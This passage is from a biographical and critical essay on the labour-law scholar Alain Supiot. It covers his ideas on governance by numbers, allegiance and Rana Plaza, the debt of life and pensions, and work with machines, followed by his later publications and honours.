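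On 4 September 2012 a Lyon court banned the system. It could do so because France's highest civil court had already held that a management method can amount to harassment even if no manager means any harm, and that judges may suspend ways of organising work that endanger mental health. Supiot compares such rulings to an immune response. The comparison is apt in a way he may not have intended, since an immune response follows infection and a judge could examine the system only after staff had suffered under it.

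### Allegiance and Rana Plaza

In the second half of his argument, Supiot reasons that if law no longer protects people because it has become one more instrument of calculation, they will naturally turn to somebody stronger for protection. In his 2013–14 summary, he borrows a Chinese distinction between government by laws and government by men. Under government by men, people's standing depends on their place in a network of ties, in which each person serves the one above and relies on the loyalty of those below. European feudalism was one version, in which a vassal gave his service in return for land to live on.

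Supiot sees this kind of tie returning in employment. The older contract exchanged a fixed amount of time for a fixed wage. Now the employee has to be available and quick to respond, and the terms are becoming vague. The British zero-hours contract is the extreme case, because it guarantees no work. There were 1.4 million of these contracts in early 2014, and 583,000 people had one for their main job. In return, employers take on duties that look almost paternal. Since 1992, French courts have required them to keep their employees' skills up to date, and a law of June 2013 made them consider an employee's family situation in some agreements that override the individual contract.

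Supiot's main case is the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed clothing factories. The collapse, on 24 April 2013, killed 1,133 people. Supiot reports that the labour of making a T-shirt accounted for 0.6 per cent of its price in Western shops, a hundredth of the retailer's margin. On a ten-euro shirt, the workers shared six cents and the retailer kept six euros, so doubling the workers' pay would have cost another six cents.

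In principle, the Western brands were not responsible for the deaths, because the factories belonged to separate companies. Supiot calls this separation a firewall. It let the brands control production without being responsible for it, but it could not protect their reputations once the public had seen the pictures.

Within three weeks, on 15 May, a group of brands concluded a safety agreement under the ILO's auspices. Suppliers had to accept inspections, make the repairs inspectors ordered and train their staff, or lose orders from every brand that had signed. The brands promised to keep buying from Bangladesh over the long term, on terms that let factories afford the repairs. They shared the cost of inspection and training in proportion to their business in the country. A supplier's workers could also bring claims directly against the brand.

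Supiot sees in this the elements of a feudal tie, in which the lord watches the vassal, supports him and answers for him. The brands are also vassals in this scheme. When American prosecutors suspect a foreign multinational of bribery or of breaking an embargo, the company can avoid trial by confessing in detail, paying a fine that may reach billions of dollars, and accepting a monitor whom the prosecutor trusts. A company that refuses risks losing access to the American market.

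The Bangladesh agreement also complicates the more pessimistic side of his argument. It gave garment workers a claim that ordinary company law had denied them, and the brands that signed no longer competed on safety costs. Allegiance can protect people, sometimes better than the earlier law did, but this protection covers only the suppliers of brands that chose to sign.

### Objections

People can use numbers to protect the weak as well as to put pressure on them. Without mortality tables, nobody would have known that poor workers died younger, and Supiot himself says that social law was the first large body of law based on distinctions that statistics revealed. He adds that others in the same period used statistics to justify sterilising people they called unfit. His own argument about Rana Plaza also relies on two percentages.

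Supiot's distinction between laws and targets is a partial reply. A maximum working week is a number, but it sets a limit that a worker can ask a judge to enforce. A sales ranking sets no limit. This reply works better for the bank in Lyon than for the European budget rules, which states adopted by treaty and which also restrain those who govern. His complaint about those rules concerns democracy, and he cites in support the German constitutional court's 2009 ruling on the Union's "democratic deficit".

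Drucker had warned that targets must never become a means of domination, that some goals resist measurement, and that chasing a single goal is irrational. A manager might therefore object that the bank misused a sound method. Supiot quotes the warnings with admiration and answers that firms made all three mistakes anyway. This is a strong point about what happened, but it leaves open whether a firm with a decent union and a sceptical boss could use targets without harm. Supiot seems to doubt it, since he thinks the confusion of indicator and goal is built into governance by numbers.

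The most obvious objection to the feudal comparison is that an employee can resign and a supplier can look for other customers. Stergiou endorses the comparison, noting that under feudalism people got protection only through their ties to a network. Supiot, who says twice that he does not mean a return to the Middle Ages, argues that legal structures come in a few basic types and that when one weakens, an older one tends to resurface in a new form. Understood this way, the comparison is useful where it reveals something that the word "contract" hides, as in Bangladesh. It is probably too strong for ordinary salaried employees, who still have a labour code and a court.

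### The ILO commission and the closing lecture

From 2016 to 2018 Supiot sat on the ILO's Global Commission on the Future of Work, according to the Collège de France's *Alain Supiot*. Its report, *Work for a Brighter Future*, came out in January 2019. The commission advocated a "human-in-command" approach to artificial intelligence, in which people take the final decisions that affect work. Because the report is a collective text, the phrase cannot be attributed to Supiot. He also edited the ILO's 480-page centenary book on work in the twenty-first century in 2019.

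He gave his closing lecture on 22 May 2019 and took its title, *Le travail n'est pas une marchandise* ("Labour is not a commodity"), from the Declaration of Philadelphia. He argued that the content and meaning of work, to which the subtitle refers, are both matters of justice.

In the allegiance lectures, Supiot had already pointed out that the ILO's 1919 constitution calls for a *régime de travail réellement humain*, a truly human system of work, which can mean either that the work itself must be human or that only the conditions around it must be. Governments, employers and unions settled for the second reading, arguing over pay, hours, physical safety and the right to organise, and left the direction of work to the engineers.

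In Supiot's view, work is human when people can put something of themselves into it. Employers prevent this when they forbid workers to think, as Taylor did, or cut them off from the reality behind the symbols they handle. A trader who sees only prices might be an example, even if well paid.

It is less clear what a lawyer can do with it. The Lyon court could ban a ranking system for endangering people's health, but it had no test for whether selling savings accounts was worth doing, and few people would want a judge to decide that. The courses on economic democracy suggest a better route. If workers have a real say in how the firm runs, they can argue about the content and purpose of their work themselves.

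## Emeritus work, honours and present role, 2019–2026

Supiot has been professor emeritus since 2019. He has no chair or institute to run, but he still lectures and publishes. He agreed to speak in Nantes on 25 November 2025 for the eightieth anniversary of French social security. According to the Nantes Institute for Advanced Study's *The Principle of Solidarity in the Development of Social Security* (2025), he would start from the first article of the Social Security Code, which bases the system on national solidarity. On 19 March 2026 he opened a humanities festival at the Campus Condorcet, outside Paris, with the lecture "Pourquoi travailler… et comment ?" ("Why work, and how?"). His latest publication is an essay on Montesquieu and labour law, which the Collège de France announced on 7 September 2026.

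He also still edits the series "Poids et mesures du monde", which has moved from the publisher Fayard to Seuil. Since 2021 it has included books by Carlos Lopes on African development, Osamu Nishitani on American ideas of freedom, Danouta Liberski-Bagnoud on what Africans can teach about inhabiting land, and Annie Montaut on three thousand years of Indian ecology.

### The pandemic and the limits of science

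On 12 March 2020 President Macron, in a televised speech about the coronavirus, seemed to abandon his faith in markets. An interviewer asked Supiot whether this was a denial. Supiot (2020), in *Only the shock with reality can awaken from a dogmatic sleep*, instead called it a shock of reality. He argued that people had believed the world could be managed like a company, and had now run into risks nobody could calculate. The financial crash of 2008 had been a similar shock.

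In a short text for a collection by Collège professors that year, Supiot wrote that those who govern cannot expect science to set the course and so relieve them of their responsibility.

Supiot's essay "Foucault's Mistake" (2021) appeared in French in 2022, with the subtitle "Reflections on biopower", in a volume for the jurist Catherine Labrusse-Riou. Biopower was Michel Foucault's word for power that manages the life and health of whole populations, for instance through hygiene or birth rates. Foucault thought it worked more through norms than through laws, and that law was losing ground to it. Given the view of law in *Homo juridicus*, it is easy to see why Supiot would object. If law is only a fading technique of power, there is little difference between imposing a curfew and striking it down in court, whereas for Supiot the judge who strikes it down appeals to something that also binds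 the government.

*La Justice au travail* (2022) is a 67-page booklet on "some lessons of history". Supiot had used the same title, which can mean either "justice in the workplace" or "justice at work", for his opening lecture at the Blois history festival in October 2021. He made a related argument in a 2021 interview with the historian Arnaud Teyssier. As the Collège de France's *Reflections on the French social model* summarises it, France founded its politics on equality between citizens, but wage labour made many of them subordinates for most of the day. The state therefore created a "social citizenship" to extend the political kind.

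Supiot contrasts this model with an English one that exalts the individual and a German one that exalts society. The contrast is perhaps too neat, given how much he credited to Germany and Britain in his inaugural lecture.

### The Bangkok speech

In Bangkok on 29 June 2025, Supiot received the Bob Hepple Award for Lifetime Achievement in Labour Law. The biennial award had never gone to a French scholar before, according to the Collège de France's *Droit du travail et dette de vie*. His six-page acceptance speech, published in January 2026, is probably the best short introduction to his late thought.

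It begins with his distinction between mondialisation and globalisation, this time explained through English words. "World" comes from old Germanic words for "man" and "age", whereas a globe is a geometric figure on which the same laws apply at every point. Supiot argues that the globalisers treat humanity in this geometric way, as separate particles that meet only to make contracts. He quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who compared good government to oiling a clock.

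Supiot thinks nationalism continues the same movement, though it might look like the opposite. Voters, too, now pledge allegiance, in his sense of the word, to a leader who promises to avenge their humiliations. The leader then turns their anger on scapegoats and attacks the social state, which had protected these voters.

Supiot asks for three changes. The first is the "sovereignty of limits", a phrase he had used in a 2022 essay on de Gaulle. He wants sovereign powers to stop thinking of themselves as able to do anything, and to uphold geographical limits and limits on the concentration of wealth and on damage to the Earth. The second is a "crucible universalism", in which cultures of equal dignity learn from one another and none claims to speak for reason itself. The third is the debt of life, the only one he develops.

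Hobbes, Rousseau and Rawls all imagined society as a contract between individuals. Supiot sides with two eighteenth-century jurists, Vico and Montesquieu, who thought the first social bond was descent. A child does not agree to be born, and by the time she can agree to anything, she has already received her life, several years of food and a language. She cannot give these back, but she can look after her parents when they are old and pass life on to those who come after. Supiot notes that many non-Western civilisations have long given this debt between generations a central place, citing studies of Brahmanism and of African law.

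The idea is meant to solve a legal problem. Treaties and declarations now refer to the "rights of future generations", but it is odd to give rights to people who do not exist. Supiot replaces these rights with two debts owed by the living. The ecological debt is to hand on an Earth at least as fit to live in as the one they inherited. The educational debt is to teach children enough for them to give their lives a meaning they can share.

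A debt to unborn people may seem as odd as a right held by them. Supiot can reply that the debt is based on something the debtors have already received. This is an advantage in theory but helps less in court, because somebody alive still has to bring the claim, and Supiot does not say who.

### Pensions as the worked example

In Supiot's view, pay-as-you-go pensions already give the law a working model of the debt of life. Today's workers pay for today's pensioners and expect the next generation to do the same for them, so no generation is repaid by the one it supported. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss described this pattern as indirect reciprocity, and a contract between two parties cannot easily reproduce it.

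In a funded scheme, workers save into a fund that invests the money and later pays them a pension. Supiot says such schemes exist to support the financial markets and set generations against each other. For example, a retired teacher's pension fund may own shares in a warehouse company. The fund benefits if the company pays higher dividends, which can leave less money for the warehouse workers' wages.

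He names the World Bank's 1994 report *Averting the Old Age Crisis* as a source of the policy he opposes. The Bank's main worry was ageing. If there are four workers for every pensioner and each pays 10 euros, the pensioner receives 40. With only two workers, each must pay 20 or the pension falls to 20. The debt of life does not settle whether to raise contributions or cut pensions. It may make the choice harder, because workers owe something to their children as well as to their parents, and higher contributions leave less for schools.

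Funding pensions does not remove the difficulty. Whether pensioners live on a state pension or on dividends, they consume what others produce that year, and their shares are worth little if the next generation produces little. This supports Supiot's view that generations depend on one another regardless of the law. It also weakens his contrast between the two systems, since both give pensioners a claim on the work of younger people. His point about the warehouse is stronger, because there the form of the claim gives pensioners an interest in low wages.

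### Machines at work

Supiot calls the modern employee a "bipedal computer". The Belgian newspaper *L'Écho* took the headline of its interview with him on 30 May 2024 from this phrase, and he used it again in Bangkok. The phrase sums up what he said in his Collège lectures about managers who take the computer as their model. He had already expressed the idea in a 2010 interview titled "People are not programmable computers".

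In Bangkok he added the argument that machines now have a hold on people's minds as well as their bodies, and that this extends beyond the workplace to children from an early age. He adopted Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" for the business of collecting data about people's behaviour to predict and steer it. He spoke of the "so-called" intelligence of machines and wanted it to serve human intelligence. This demand would still apply if the machines were intelligent, and is if anything harder to meet when they are cleverer than the people who use them.

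That demand is a principle that no court could apply as it stands. Supiot added two more legal proposals. The first would extend workers' rights to organise, bargain and strike to the content and meaning of work, so that a union could negotiate over what a scheduling program may be used to decide. The second would leave workers free, alone or together, to oppose and refuse tasks likely to harm the human mind or the environment. He bases both on a clause in the Declaration of Philadelphia about jobs in which people can use their full skill and contribute most to the common well-being.

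The second proposal would go well beyond existing French law, which lets employees withdraw from a situation they reasonably believe puts their own life or health in serious and imminent danger. Suppose a firm tells a programmer to make a video app harder for ten-year-olds to put down. Under Supiot's proposal she could refuse, whereas the existing right would not help her because she is in no danger herself.

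Supiot does not say who would decide whether the app is harmful, how likely the harm must be, or whether the programmer would keep her pay in the meantime. Her refusal would also achieve little if a colleague were given the task instead. A deeper difficulty is that an employee who may judge the purpose of an order is much less subordinate. Supiot would probably welcome that. He has always held that labour law should limit obedience, but until now the limits mostly protected the worker, and this one would protect other people.

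The proposal on strikes also starts from a weak position. Supiot notes that the international employers' organisation has attacked the recognition of a right to strike in international law since 2012. He had titled a 2022 essay on the ILO "La faillite normative", referring to the organisation's bankruptcy as a setter of standards.

### Bossuet and Montesquieu

In his two most recent projects, Supiot returns to writers of the old monarchy. One is Jacques-Bénigne Bossuet (1627–1704), a bishop and the most famous preacher of Louis XIV's reign. Supiot had published one of Bossuet's sermons in 2015, in a 69-page book. The new edition, *De la dignité des pauvres et des devoirs des riches*, came out on 6 February 2026 and is more than twice as long. It contains two sermons and a panegyric on poverty, with an essay by Supiot on "reversals of the order of the world".

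Bossuet preached that in society the poor seem to exist to serve the rich, but that in the Church the poor hold the first rank and the rich may enter only if they serve the poor. The Collège de France's *On the dignity of the poor and the duties of the rich* (2026) presents the texts as a reminder for an age that celebrates getting rich while poverty grows. Supiot made a similar complaint to the newspaper *L'Humanité* in 2022, saying that a society whose ideal for its young people is to become millionaires condemns itself to repeated crises.

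Bossuet's thought fits awkwardly with a defence of the social state, because he asked the rich for charity and did not seek to change the social order. The poor in his congregation had dignity but no claim they could take to a judge. Still, in the sermon he places the duty on those who have more, which is close to what Supiot means by a debt.

For the 2021 tercentenary of Montesquieu's *Persian Letters*, a novel in which Persian travellers describe France, Supiot wrote an introduction in the form of news from the twenty-first century for Montesquieu. He recalled this in a conversation about the book (Supiot 2022, in *L'imaginaire juridique, représentations collectives, us et coutumes*). His 2026 essay, "Montesquieu, légiste du travail", presents Montesquieu as a jurist of labour. Although Montesquieu was a nobleman who died in 1755, before the factories, he wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws*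 that a man is poor because he does not work, not because he owns nothing, and that the state owes every citizen a secure living and a way of life that does not damage health.

The essay appeared in a volume for the legal historian Jean-Pierre Le Crom, who once directed Supiot's old research unit at Nantes. In their *Introduction*, Lohou and Barragan point out that the history of labour law became a field of research only in the 1980s.

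### Honours and readers

Foreign universities began to honour Supiot well before he retired. Louvain gave him an honorary doctorate in 2003, Thessaloniki in 2017, and Liège and Buenos Aires in 2019. The University of Liège singled out his use of labour law as a tool for analysing societies and his command of Durkheim, Marx and Weber. The British Academy elected him to its law section in 2015 as a Corresponding Fellow, a rank for scholars based outside Britain, and credits him with 34 books, alone or with others. The city of Nantes gave him its medal in 2013, the year he stepped down as director of the institute.

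In September 2020, the published version of Supiot's closing lecture won the tenth-anniversary prize for the best book on the world of work. Fellow labour lawyers gave him the Hepple award, and he told them that no recognition could mean more to him.

Supiot has also had influence through his students and through translation. He supervised 23 completed doctoral theses, and the May 2026 list of his publications includes articles and chapters in twelve foreign languages, among them Arabic, Korean and Russian. In October 2025 the Collège announced an Italian volume on his thought, *Il limite del diritto, il diritto dei limiti* ("The limit of law, the law of limits"), whose title refers to a theme of his late work. The *Hellenic Review of European and Comparative Law* marked the Greek translation of *Governance by Numbers* with a special issue devoted to him, to which he contributed an article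 on globalisation and identity. The issue is presented as a homage, so it is probably not the best source for criticism of his work.

The Malian jurist Ousmane Sidibé makes more demanding use of Supiot's ideas in *Repenser le statut du travail* (2023), an African contribution to rethinking the status of work. Supiot wrote the preface and later published most of it as the article "Learning from Africa". Most workers in Mali have no formal employment contract, so the gap in protection that Supiot's group found in Europe in 1998 is far wider there.
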